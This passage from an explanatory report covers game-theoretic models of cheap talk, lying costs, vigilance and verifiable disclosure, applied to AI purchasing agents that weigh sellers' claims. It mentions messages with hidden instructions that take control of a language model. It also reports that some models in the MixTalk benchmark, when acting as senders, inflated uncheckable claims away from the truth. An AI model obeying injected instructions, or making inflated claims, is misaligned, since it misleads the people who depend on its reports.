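If the investor will consult the adviser again, saying "buy" harms her reputation even when she turns out to be right. With the same numbers, his confidence that she is well-meaning drops from 50 to 44 percent if the asset does well, and to 17 percent if it does badly. Saying "don't buy" would prove that she is well-meaning, so she may say it even when her research favours the asset, to make him listen to her later. Under Morris's assumption of squared losses, she does so with these numbers if the later decision is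 more than about twelve times as important as the present one. Morris shows that if she cares enough about her reputation, her first-round advice conveys no information in any equilibrium.

Watching for bias leads biased advisers to moderate their advice and helps the investor learn whom to trust, but it can also suppress honest advice. Morris finds that any of these three effects can be the largest. In some cases the investor would do better if he could promise not to hold the first recommendation against the adviser.

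### What happens when lying has a cost

So far, a false statement has harmed the dishonest sender only by damaging his reputation. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a direct cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. This cost might come from a random audit, the work of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying. In his main example the cost is k times the square of the distance between the claim and the truth.

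Return to the garage, and give it a bias of $250, at which free talk conveys nothing and the typical error is $289. Now set k = 1, so that misstating the cost by $100 is as unpleasant for the garage as a budget $100 away from the one it wants. Solving Kartik's equations for this case gives the following pattern:

| True cost | What the garage claims | What the agent budgets |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $263 | $100 |
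| $400 | $630 | $400 |
| $650 | $893 | $650 |
| Anything above about $660 | $1,000 | $830 |

Below $660, each repair cost leads to a different claim, so the agent can work out the exact cost from the claim. Above $660, the garages have too little room to exaggerate, and all claim the maximum. The agent's typical error is $57, about the same as when lying costs nothing and the bias is only $10. If lying is a quarter as costly, each repair cost leads to a different claim only below about $275, and the typical error is $178.

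The garage gains nothing from most of this exaggeration, but it can't stop, because if it wrote "$400" for a $400 job, the agent would assume it was a $200 job and budget $200. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying, which depends only on the accepted meaning of the words, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets them. The claim of $630 is a lie, but it doesn't deceive an agent that expects the exaggeration. An agent that took the claim literally would overspend by $230, and one that dismissed it as cheap talk would miss that it reveals the exact figure of $400.

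Credulous readers can have a similar effect. Kartik shows that a probability q that the reader takes claims at face value acts like a lying cost with k = q ÷ (1 − q). If a garage exaggerates too much to a credulous reader, it gets a larger budget than it wants. This deters exaggeration only while the garage's bias is limited. A car's owner, who wants to sell it whatever its condition, has no reason to exaggerate less.

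### The rational model of vigilance

In the car example, the seller was either completely honest or completely strategic. Many advisers are somewhere in between, like a friend who earns a bonus for recommending a credit card but would not want you to end up with a terrible one. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths built a model for such cases in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (2024). It extends the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which a listener interprets words by working out why a speaker would choose them.

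Let R_L(a) be the listener's reward from taking action a, and R_S(a) the speaker's reward when the listener takes it. The speaker's benevolence is λ, a number from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. The speaker cares about the joint reward

λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

To choose an utterance u, the speaker predicts how a literal listener would respond. This imagined listener believes that u is true and usually takes the action that then looks best. If π(a | u) is the probability that such a listener takes action a, the speaker chooses u with a probability proportional to

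exp{β × Σ_a [λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)] × π(a | u)}

The parameter β sets how reliably the speaker picks the most rewarding utterance. At β = 0 the choice is random.

The real listener, who is vigilant, then applies Bayes' rule. For each possible value of R_L, she estimates how likely the speaker would have been to say u if that value were correct. She weights this likelihood by her prior and averages over whatever she doesn't know about R_S and λ.

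Suppose a friend recommends card A over card B. Exactly one of them is better for the listener, each is equally likely to be the better one, and choosing it gains her 1. The friend gets a bonus worth s if she takes card A. For simplicity, let the literal listener always take the recommended card, and set β at 10, as Oktar and colleagues do in their simulations. With λ = 0.5 and s = 1, the friend almost always recommends A when A is better. When B is better, A offers a joint reward of 0.5 through the bonus and B offers 0.5 through the listener's gain, so the friend recommends each half the time. The probability that A is better, given the recommendation, is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or 67 percent. Other values give these posteriors:

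| Benevolence λ | No bonus | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 53% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 93% | 67% |
| 0.8 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A bonus for recommending a card makes a fairly selfish friend's advice worthless but hardly affects the value of a devoted friend's. It lowers trust because it gives the listener another explanation for the recommendation, even though it doesn't affect which card is better.

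The first row follows from the formulas. At λ = 0, R_L drops out of the joint reward, so the speaker's choice of u depends only on R_S. If R_S and R_L are unrelated, the probability of u is the same for every value of R_L and cancels out of Bayes' rule, so the posterior equals the prior. If they are related, a purely selfish recommendation can still be informative. For example, a listener who doesn't know which card pays her friend can infer it from his advice, and if the two of them split the bonus, she gains from that card too.

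### Where the model departs from equilibrium

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use the model as a standard for language models. They describe the audience the speaker imagines as a "non-vigilant, purely literal listener", but the actual listener is vigilant and does not take the speaker purely literally. In an equilibrium, the speaker would expect the listener to discount the claim and would allow for that.

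The garage example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a purely selfish garage would want the agent to budget $240 more than the true cost, and this garage has a benevolence of 0.5. With squared losses, its joint reward is highest when the agent budgets $120 above the true cost. For a $400 job it writes "$520", expecting the agent to believe it. The vigilant agent subtracts $120 and gets the exact cost. But a garage that expected this fixed discount would offset it by writing "$640", and the vigilant agent would budget $520. This is why the equilibrium for the same bias is much vaguer.

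The vigilance model is therefore a suitable benchmark when senders don't expect scepticism, which may be true of a friend chatting about credit cards. It can lead to too much trust in a professional who has studied how his readers discount claims. The two approaches give the same result when the sender is purely selfish and his rewards are unrelated to the listener's, because his recommendation then has no influence on the decision under either approach.

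### How well the model fits human judgements

Oktar and colleagues first tested the model's predictions on 77 adults in the United States. Participants imagined a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommending a credit card, with a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. They trusted the card less as the bonus grew, but the drop was smaller when they considered the recommender more altruistic. The researchers did not fit the model to these answers, so the study supports the direction of the effects but not their size.

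A larger study, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), did fit the model, in two preregistered experiments. In the first, 626 participants judged recommendations of credit cards, houses or medicines, again with four advisers and four sizes of incentive. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them (λ) and how attractive each incentive was (R_S). The researchers fitted three further parameters. Across the 16 combinations in each scenario, the model's predictions correlated with the average judgements at 0.94 to 0.99. For individual participants, the median correlation was 0.74.

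In that experiment, a much simpler rule explained as much of the variation in all the answers as the Bayesian model did, about 32 percent. The rule subtracts the adviser's incentive from his benevolence and has no fitted parameters. It also scored better on a standard measure that penalises complexity. The Bayesian model was better only at predicting how the effect of a larger incentive varied from one adviser to another.

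In the second experiment, with 555 participants, the Bayesian model and the subtraction rule made different predictions. The adviser now shared the referral bonus with the listener, and the other two scenarios linked the rewards in similar ways. A larger incentive should therefore have increased trust, and it did. The Bayesian model's correlation with the average judgements was 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the subtraction rule's was negative, between −0.21 and −0.59. A rule that adds the incentive would have worked here, but no single rule of this kind fits both experiments. People might still switch between simple rules depending on the situation.

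These correlations measure whether participants' trust followed the right pattern, not whether it was at the right level, so participants who trusted every adviser twice as much as they should could still score close to 1. In the second experiment, the researchers also explained how the rewards were linked and excluded 83 participants who had not understood. The experiments therefore show that people can combine motives and incentives sensibly when both are clear to them, but not that people notice hidden incentives or discount claims by the right amount.

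Evidence from tasks with a correct answer is mixed. In the two-player game of *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, competition made advice more likely to be dishonest and reduced its influence on the second player, as a rational discount would. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had people guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues whose providers had different intentions. They report limits in how well people reason when the clues are random or deliberately misleading.

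## What follows from verifiable evidence, and from its absence?

An agent can believe a claim that a seller proves, whatever the seller's motives. Those motives still matter when the seller leaves something out, because a seller with good news would normally show it.

### How silence unravels

Suppose five kinds of used car look identical in their listings but are worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000, and each kind is equally common. Every owner has an inspection certificate that states his car's value. He can show it for free or withhold it, but he can't alter it. The agent competes with other buyers, so it offers whatever it expects the car to be worth.

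If every owner kept his certificate back, the agent would offer the average, $6,000. The owner of a $10,000 car would then gain $4,000 by showing his certificate. Once the agent expects him to show it, a silent owner must have one of the other four cars, which are worth $5,000 on average. That gives the owner of an $8,000 car even more reason to show his own certificate, and the same reasoning continues down the list:

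| Cars whose owners are silent | Offer for a silent owner's car | Gain to the best silent owner from showing his certificate |
|---|---|---|
| All five | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| $8,000 and below | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| $6,000 and below | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| $4,000 and below | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| $2,000 only | $2,000 | $0 |

In equilibrium, only the owner of the worst car has no reason to show evidence of its value, so the agent should offer a silent owner $2,000. The agent therefore learns what every car is worth, although the owners of the $2,000 and $4,000 cars would have done better if everyone had stayed silent. If the owners could not prove their claims, they would all say their car was worth $10,000, and the agent would learn nothing.

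Economists call this process unraveling and usually trace it to Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*. It also applies to vague proof. If an owner proves only that his car is worth "at least $6,000", the agent should assume it is worth exactly $6,000, since the owner of a better car would have proved more.

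### What the argument needs

The argument holds only if the agent knows that the owner has a certificate and wants a high offer. Showing the certificate must also be free, and forging it must be impossible.

To see why the last condition matters, suppose the agent can't tell whether the certificate holder is the owner or a rival buyer who wants the agent to bid low, and each is equally likely. If the agent values a car at $6,000 after silence, the owner hides the certificates of the $2,000 and $4,000 cars, and the rival hides those of the $8,000 and $10,000 cars. The hidden cars are worth $6,000 on average, so the agent's estimate is correct and nobody has a reason to change. The agent can now infer from silence that the car is probably very good or very bad, but not which. *Essays on Communication and Signaling*, an MIT thesis, finds that a sender's evidence cannot be fully informative when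 the receiver doesn't know his bias. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021), a seller who would lose money on a sale wants to disclose only bad news.

The agent also needs to know what there is to disclose. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose product may have harmful effects that only some consumers have thought of. The firm is less likely to disclose these effects when more consumers are unaware of them. Even a reader who knows that something is missing has to draw the inference from its absence, and people often fail to.

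### When the seller may have nothing to show

Some owners never had their cars inspected, and an owner can't prove that he has no certificate. Dye added this possibility to the model in 1985. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a seller has evidence of his exact quality with probability q, whatever that quality is. He shows the evidence if his quality is above t, the quality the agent would assume without it, and hides it if his quality is below t.

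The silent sellers are then a mixture. A share 1 − q of all sellers have no evidence, and their average quality is 1/2. A share qt have evidence of a quality below t, and their average is t/2. The agent should take the weighted average:

estimate after silence = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt]

A seller exactly at the cut-off does equally well by showing his evidence or hiding it, so this estimate must equal t. Rearranging gives

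qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

If s is the square root of 1 − q, the positive solution is

t = s ÷ (1 + s)

This number is both the quality below which sellers hide their evidence and the right estimate of a silent seller's quality. A share s of all sellers stay silent, and a silent seller is hiding evidence with probability 1 − s.

| Probability q that a seller has evidence | Cut-off, and right estimate after silence | Share of sellers who stay silent | Probability that a silent seller is hiding evidence |
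|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half of sellers have evidence, silence should lower the agent's estimate only from 0.50 to 0.41, because most silent sellers have nothing to show. As the share with evidence (q) rises, sellers disclose more, a result that Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, trace to Jung and Kwon (1988). Silence implies the worst possible signal only when the sender is certain to have evidence, as *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) notes. Even if 99 sellers in 100 have evidence, the right estimate after silence is still 0.09, not 0.

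The formula also limits how sceptical an agent can reasonably be. Kartik and colleagues show for a general distribution of evidence that the equilibrium estimate is the lowest that any cut-off could produce. The average quality of silent sellers is lowest when those hiding evidence are exactly the sellers with evidence of quality below that average, as happens in equilibrium. So if half of sellers have evidence, an agent that estimates a silent seller's quality at less than 0.41 is too sceptical, whatever rule it thinks sellers follow.

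An agent that ignores silence will estimate 0.5, and one that always assumes the worst will estimate 0. When q is 0.5, assuming the worst adds about 23 times as much squared error as ignoring silence. The two mistakes add the same error when q is 8/9, where the right estimate is 0.25. Assuming the worst is therefore the better rule of thumb only if more than about nine in ten sellers hold evidence.

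Silence can also change a purchase that words could not. Suppose 80 percent of gearboxes are sound and the agent needs to be two thirds confident to buy. With talk alone, it buys whatever the owner writes. Now suppose a share q of owners have a reliable inspection report, and those whose report is bad leave it out. The probability that the gearbox is sound when the listing has no report is

0.8(1 − q) ÷ [0.8(1 − q) + 0.2]

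This falls below two thirds once q is above one half. In a market where most owners have a report, the agent should reject a listing without one.

### True evidence that the seller selected

A seller can also mislead with true evidence by showing only part of it. Suppose a good product gets a good review with probability 0.7 and a poor product gets one with probability 0.3. A message's strength as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the message is if the product is good than if it is poor. A good review that the agent picks at random has a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, and raises the agent's confidence that the product is good from 50 to 70 percent.

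Now suppose the seller has five reviews and room to show one. He can show a good one unless all five are bad, so the ratio is

(1 − 0.3⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.7⁵) = 0.998 ÷ 0.832 ≈ 1.2

The same review now raises the agent's confidence only to 55 percent. If the seller had ten reviews to choose from, the ratio would be 1.03 and the review would be almost worthless. Showing more reviews helps, but less than if they were picked at random. Three good reviews that the seller selects from five have a ratio of 5.1, compared with 12.7 for three good reviews picked at random.

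The calculation assumes that the seller had room for only one review. If he could have shown all five and the agent knows it, unraveling applies, and the agent should treat the four missing reviews as bad. One good review and four bad ones have a ratio of 0.08, which cuts the agent's confidence to 7 percent. The agent therefore needs to find out how many reviews exist and how many the seller could have shown, neither of which appears in the review.

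Sometimes the agent can't learn the total amount of evidence. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers a hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to investors. The investors don't know when this trial period began, so the manager can cut early weeks from the record and present the rest as complete, though he can't cut weeks from the middle. Investors can't rule out that he has cut a bad start, however long the record he shows.

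Jiang finds that the manager often shows more of his record than he seems to need to look his best. Suppose his weekly returns, from oldest to newest, were low, low, high, low, high, high. The last two weeks contain two more high returns than low ones, and so do the last four. The two extracts are equally good at face value, but in the equilibria Jiang studies the manager shows at least the last four weeks, including a low return. Funds with longer records show longer extracts, so investors think less of a short one, which may come from a fund with little else to show.

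An unflattering detail is therefore weak evidence of candour. Jiang describes a model by Dziuda (2011) that leads to a similar conclusion for another reason. In that model, some senders are honest and reveal everything, and a strategic sender includes some unfavourable evidence to seem honest too. The dishonest car seller in the previous section, who admitted a fault in one car to sell the next, had much the same motive.

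### When showing or hiding has a price

If evidence costs something to show, unraveling stops before it reaches the lowest-quality sellers. Suppose every seller has evidence and showing it costs c, in the same units as quality. Silent sellers have qualities from 0 up to a cut-off t, so their average is t/2. A seller at the cut-off gets t − c by showing his evidence and t/2 by hiding it. These are equal when t = 2c, so the right estimate of a silent seller's quality is c. If cars are worth up to $10,000 and a certificate costs $500, owners of cars worth less than $1,000 stay silent, and the agent should value a silent owner's car at $500.

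The cost might be a lawyer's fee or the loss of a trade secret. Hiding evidence can be costly too. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 because it had not reported hundreds of death and injury claims. Their model covers both cases, and applying it to the uniform example with q = 0.5 gives these results:

| Cost | Quality below which sellers hide evidence | Right estimate after silence |
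|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| 0.1 for showing evidence | 0.518 | 0.418 |
| 0.1 for hiding evidence | 0.318 | 0.418 |

The costs strongly affect how much the agent learns, but here they barely affect what it should infer from silence. A fee for showing evidence adds better sellers to the silent group, while a penalty for hiding it removes some of the sellers who had lowered the group's average.

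According to *Damages and Materiality* (2024), Dye concluded in 2017 that higher damages for non-disclosure lead to less disclosure. One explanation is that damages insure buyers against overpaying, so they offer a silent seller more. *Damages and Materiality* uses a different model and predicts the opposite, that higher damages may lead a firm to switch sooner from selective to full disclosure. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), a higher fee for showing evidence can also increase the probability of disclosure rather than reduce it.

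Costs also complicate the advice to consult a second source. With cheap talk, hearing from two experts with opposite biases always helps. When showing evidence is costly, Kartik and colleagues find that adding a second sender can leave the agent worse off, even if the two senders have opposing interests. A seller at the cut-off knows his product is better than the agent will assume if he stays silent. He expects the other sender's evidence to correct part of that error, so he has less reason to pay to show his own. If hiding evidence is costly instead, each sender discloses more when there is another. With no cost either way, each sender discloses what he would have disclosed alone, and the agent gains from having both.

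### When the agent can only buy or walk away

In the five-car example, the agent raised its offer each time its estimate improved. An agent that faces a fixed price can only buy or not buy, so a seller who has already persuaded it gains nothing by proving more. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, show what the seller can then withhold. Any rule that assigns one action to each state is an equilibrium outcome if the seller does at least as well in every state as he would by proving the whole truth, and the agent finds each action worthwhile given what it has learned.

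In an example from *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026), quality is again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer takes a premium bundle if she expects a quality of at least 0.75. In one version, the seller profits only from the bundle. Suppose every seller with a quality above 0.5 proves only that it is above 0.5. Their average quality is 0.75, so the buyer takes the bundle from all of them. The half with a quality below 0.75 would have lost the sale by proving their exact quality, and the rest have no reason to be more precise.

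The same game has an equilibrium with full disclosure, in which the buyer reads "above 0.5" as barely above 0.5 and turns the bundle down. Sellers with a quality above 0.75 then have to prove it. Both equilibria are rational, but the buyer does better with full disclosure. In this example, the sceptical reading also leaves her no worse off if sellers are pooling, because at an average of exactly 0.75 she is indifferent about the bundle.

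A seller can withhold information in stranger ways when there is an intermediate option. If he earns 60 percent as much from the plain product as from the bundle, then in his best equilibrium he sends the same message for products of quality between about 0.19 and 0.25 as for those above 0.75. The excellent products raise the group's average quality to 0.75, so the poor ones sell along with them.

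Titova and Zhang also compare the seller with one who can commit to a reporting rule in advance, as in Bayesian persuasion. When the buyer has only two actions and the range of states is continuous, the seller can do just as well without commitment, provided his messages are verifiable. Bayesian persuasion may therefore describe some sellers who cannot commit to a rule but can support their claims with documents.

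### Checking what the seller points to

So far the seller has supplied the proof, but often the agent has to do the checking and can't check everything. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, study a buyer who can check one attribute of a product after hearing from a seller who always wants the sale. The seller's claims can't prove anything, but they can influence which attribute the buyer checks.

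Suppose a car has three features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and each good one is worth $4,000 to the agent's client. The price is $4,800. If the seller says nothing, the agent checks one feature at random. If that feature is good, the car is worth $8,000 on average and the agent buys. If it is bad, the car is worth $4,000 on average and the agent does not buy. The agent buys half the time and gains an average of $1,600 per car considered.

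If the seller instead names his best feature and the agent checks it, the check will pass unless all three features are bad, so the agent buys seven times out of eight. The seller has no reason to lie, because naming a worse feature could only lower his chance of a sale. The agent's average gain rises to $1,800, because a failed check now means that all three features are bad. But a pass now implies an average value of $6,857 rather than $8,000, because the seller chose which feature to check. An agent that overlooked this would overpay by accepting a price of $7,500.

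This arrangement fails at prices above about $5,333, because the agent would then do better to check a feature that the seller did not name, and the seller would lose his reason to name the best one. The seller can still name his two best features without ranking them, and the agent can check one of them at random. At a price of $6,000, this leads to a sale 69 percent of the time. Ball and Gao prove that, in general, recommending more features lets the seller sustain a higher price but makes a sale less likely.

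### Proof mixed with talk

Many messages, like those that language models sent in the MixTalk game, combine claims the agent can check with claims it can't. If the seller always wants a higher estimate, the agent should in theory give the claims it can't check no weight. Kartik and colleagues note that adding cheap talk to their model would change nothing. If a seller leaves out the inspection report and writes "perfect order" instead, the agent should read the listing as if he had written nothing.

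*Communication via Hard and Soft Information* (Dasgupta, 2023) identifies when cheap talk does matter. In the model, the sender can either prove the exact state or send any message he likes. Unraveling occurs, with or without cheap talk, if and only if his payoff satisfies a condition slightly weaker than strict quasiconvexity. Roughly, the payoff must not have a peak in the middle. It can keep rising with the receiver's estimate, as a seller's does, or fall and then rise. An "M-shaped" payoff, with two peaks and a dip between them, is necessary for cheap talk to prevent unraveling that would otherwise occur.

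A garage might have such a payoff. Suppose a repair could cost anything from $0 to $1,000 and the garage has a diagnostic printout with the exact figure. The garage earns most if the agent expects a cost of $250 and books a small repair, or expects $750 and books a large one. It earns nothing if the agent expects $0 and drives on, expects $1,000 and scraps the car, or expects $500 and goes elsewhere for a second opinion. If the garage can only show the printout or stay silent, it shows the printout, because the agent would expect $500 if it stayed silent. If it can also write "under $500" or "over $500" without proof, the agent will expect $250 or $750. Both are equally profitable, so the garage has no reason to lie and never needs to show the printout.

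Here the agent should believe the unproved claim, even though it would have learned the exact figure if such claims were impossible. Dasgupta finds several equilibria when unraveling fails, and finds that those with more disclosure are worse for the sender.

### A seller who chooses what to find out

All these models take the seller's knowledge as given, but a seller who expects the agent to treat silence as a bad sign may prefer not to know. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024), the sender secretly decides what to investigate before he reports. As long as he can prove some news good enough to leave him better off than he would be without it, the receiver interprets every message as unfavourably to him as possible and learns everything he has discovered. He can still influence her by choosing what not to find out.

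In the original car example, the gearbox has a 60 percent chance of being sound, and the agent needs to be two thirds confident to buy. If the owner can choose any test for free and prove exactly how strong the result is, his best choice is a lenient test that every sound gearbox passes, along with three quarters of faulty ones. A pass raises the agent's confidence to exactly two thirds, so it buys 90 percent of the cars. Although the owner hides no results, the agent is on average no better off than if he had never written.

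Escudé shows that the best rule for the receiver is to make only conclusive good news provable. If the agent disregards anything short of proof that the gearbox is sound, the lenient test is useless to the owner, so he chooses a perfect one. The agent then buys only the sound cars, which are 60 percent of the total, and gains $1,200 per car considered. This result requires that the owner can learn the truth for free. If a conclusive test costs him more than he would make from the sale, an agent that insists on one will not get the car.

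## What counts as too much trust?

To judge whether an agent is too trusting or too sceptical, an evaluator first has to decide how much trust would have been right. An agent buying a car, for example, can miss a good one by insisting on proof or end up with a bad one by taking the seller at their word. Game theory offers three standards for the right amount of trust, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same agent.

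### Three yardsticks

The equilibrium response is what a rational agent does when the sender is also rational and each correctly anticipates the other. The best response to the senders the agent actually meets is whatever earns it the most on average, given what those senders write in each state. The two responses are the same if the senders follow an equilibrium, but can differ widely if they don't.

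The no-message payoff, which the agent would earn by ignoring the sender, is a minimum rather than a target. A short proof shows that a rational agent can always expect to reach it. Let u(a, θ) be the agent's payoff from action a in state θ, and let a₀ be its best action without any message. After reading a message m, an agent with correct beliefs about senders chooses the action a(m) with the highest expected payoff. It could still have chosen a₀, so

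E[u(a(m), θ) | m] ≥ E[u(a₀, θ) | m]

This holds for every message. Averaging both sides over all messages, weighted by how often each one arrives, gives the agent's expected payoff from reading its messages on the left and the no-message payoff on the right. Reading therefore never lowers the expected payoff, and raises it if some message gives the agent reason to prefer another action.

The proof requires the agent to have correct beliefs about the senders, but the senders need not be honest. It also assumes that reading a message uses no resources and that a message can affect the agent only by informing it. The theory therefore doesn't cover messages with hidden instructions that take control of a language model, and Mahmud and colleagues excluded such messages from MixTalk.

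An agent that reliably earns less than the no-message payoff must therefore be misjudging its senders or acting badly on what it believes. The mistake could be too much distrust. In the example where half the sellers have evidence of their quality, suppose those sellers hide it when their quality is below 0.41. An agent that assumes a quality of 0 whenever a seller is silent has a typical error of 0.42 across all sellers. If it ignored both evidence and silence and always estimated 0.5, its typical error would be 0.29.

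### When literal belief beats equilibrium

The yardsticks give different results for the garage that wants the repair budget to be $120 above the true cost. In *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) show that when such a sender is certain the receiver will believe it, it names the figure it wants, which is the true cost plus its bias, b. A literal agent then overspends by b on every job, so its expected loss is b². With b = 0.12, the loss is 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the two-interval equilibrium and 0.083 if the agent ignores the garage.

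The next table compares four rules the agent might follow with three ways the garage might write. Each entry is the agent's typical error.

| Agent's rule | Garage adds $120 to the true cost | Garage writes only "below $260" or "above $260" | Garage always writes "$1,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the claim at face value | $120 | $188 | $577 |
| Take it at face value, then subtract $120 | $0 | $223 | $477 |
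| Treat every claim as "below $260" or "above $260" | $238 | $188 | $317 |
| Ignore the claim and budget $500 | $289 | $289 | $289 |

No rule is best against all three garages. Against the garage that adds $120, the literal agent trusts too much by the best-response yardstick, because it could have subtracted the $120. Yet its error is smaller than a rational agent's in equilibrium. An evaluator who scored agents by how closely they followed the equilibrium reading would favour an agent that makes twice the literal agent's error. Against the garage that always writes "$1,000", the equilibrium reading is worse than ignoring the claim.

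Believing the garage literally is worse than ignoring it only when b² exceeds 1/12, which means a bias above about $289. If the garage cannot name a figure above $1,000, the threshold rises to about $326. When the bias is between $250 and $289, the garage's claim conveys no information in equilibrium, but if the garage expects to be believed, the agent still does better by believing it than by ignoring it.

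A seller who always writes "sound" is far more dangerous to an agent that takes him literally, because he has no reason to limit his exaggeration. Among the older cars, 30 percent are sound. An agent that believes him buys every one and loses $800 on average, while an agent that ignores him loses nothing.

### How other readers affect the messages

A garage often can't tell whether it is writing to a literal agent or a rational one. Suppose a share α of agents are literal, and the garage adds a mark-up d to the true cost. A rational agent expects the mark-up and subtracts it, which leaves its budget b below what the garage wants. A literal agent's budget is d − b above what the garage wants. If the garage adds one more dollar, both budgets rise by a dollar. With squared losses, the garage's gain from the rational agents is proportional to (1 − α)b, and its loss from the literal ones to α(d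 − b). These balance when

d = b ÷ α

With a bias of $120 and half of agents literal, the mark-up is $240. If only a quarter are literal, it is $480.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, show that when the state has no upper limit, such inflated messages can reveal it exactly to every rational reader. When there is an upper limit, every job above some cut-off leads to the same claim of $1,000, as it does when lying is costly. The formulas in Ottaviani and Squintani's model give these results for a $120 bias:

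| Share of literal agents | Mark-up | Highest cost that the claim reveals exactly | Literal agent's typical error | Rational agent's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $120 | $880 | $115 | $12 |
| 50% | $240 | $712 | $221 | $45 |
| 25% | $480 | $520 | $396 | $96 |

If no agents are literal, the rational agent's error in the two-interval equilibrium is $188. Believing the garage literally is better than ignoring it when half of agents are literal, but worse when only a quarter are, even though the garage's bias is the same in both cases. So an evaluator can't tell from the sender's incentives alone whether literal belief is harmful.

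Any single agent gains by learning to subtract the mark-up. But as more agents learn, the garage exaggerates more, and agents who have learned and those who haven't both make larger errors. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that educating naive readers can lead senders to convey less information, and that reducing the sender's bias avoids this side effect.

Suspecting that some readers are naive is enough to make a sender inflate its claims. Kartik and colleagues point out that their result for a single reader holds even if the suspicion is wrong. Sellers who think purchasing agents are gullible will inflate their claims even if every agent is rational, and an agent that overlooks this will overpay. They also consider a financial analyst who writes to a market and cares only about its average response. If half of investors are naive, exaggerating by twice the bias moves the average by exactly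 the amount the analyst wants, even though the other half see through it.

*Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, by Chen (2011), also allows for some honest senders. A rational receiver may then respond to a more aggressive claim with a more moderate action. For example, suppose half of garages report the exact cost, and the rest write "$1,000" for every job above $600. Only an honest garage would claim $950, so the agent should budget $950. A claim of $1,000 almost always comes from a garage that exaggerates, so the agent should budget about $800. An evaluator who expects a rational agent's budget to rise whenever the claim does would mistake the lower budget for an error.

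### Which senders does an AI agent meet?

AI agents will increasingly read messages written by other language models. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested how models write such messages in a June 2026 benchmark, which they later extended. Each model was told the state, its bias and both sides' payoffs, then sent one short message. The original run covered four models, five bias levels (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12) and three framings. One framing was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed honesty. With 200 states for each combination, the run produced 12,000 messages. The extended study covered eight models and 39,569 messages.

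The researchers measured the share of uncertainty about the state that the messages removed, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. They left one model out of the averages because too many of its messages broke the required format.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

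The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as any equilibrium allows, and the framing made almost no difference. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of their figures were within 0.002 of the true state plus the bias. A sender should report that sum to a reader who believes every word, but a model that simply stated the action it wanted would report the same number.

When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, while the other four almost never did. Stating a correct interval usually made the sender worse off. The receiver was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages, so it could learn the mark-up and remove it. Against such a receiver, a sender loses less by revealing the state than by following the equilibrium. Openness therefore benefited the models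 here, and the experiment doesn't show what they would do if vagueness served them better.

The largest bias tested was also only 0.12, well below 0.25, where babbling becomes the only equilibrium. These models may be just as informative when their interests diverge further, but the benchmark can't confirm it.

In MixTalk, where senders gain from inflating some attributes, Mahmud and colleagues found that models differed widely in how far their claims as senders about uncheckable attributes departed from the truth. On a scale where 0 means no departure, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.00 and Grok 4.1 Fast about 0.4, though GPT-4.1-mini left out more than half of the attributes by weight. The right discount for an uncheckable claim therefore depends on which model wrote it, and a purchasing agent may have no way of knowing that.

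The natural benchmark for an agent with records of past deals is the best response to the sellers it has met. But those records become a poor guide if sellers can learn how the agent interprets their claims, as they might if thousands of buyers use the same model. The equilibrium response is then a better benchmark, because it allows for sellers who exaggerate more to offset a fixed discount on their claims.

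### Measuring the distance from a benchmark

An evaluator can compare the agent's change in belief with the change Bayes' rule requires. For the older cars, if half of sellers are honest, the claim "sound" should raise the agent's confidence from 30 to 46 percent. An agent that moves to 62 percent has moved about twice as far as it should, and one that moves to 38 percent about half as far. This ratio is undefined when no seller is honest, because the right change is then zero, so the evaluator has to report the difference in percentage points instead. Agents with different priors are easier to compare using odds, because when half of sellers are honest, the claim should double the odds that the gearbox is sound, whatever they were before.

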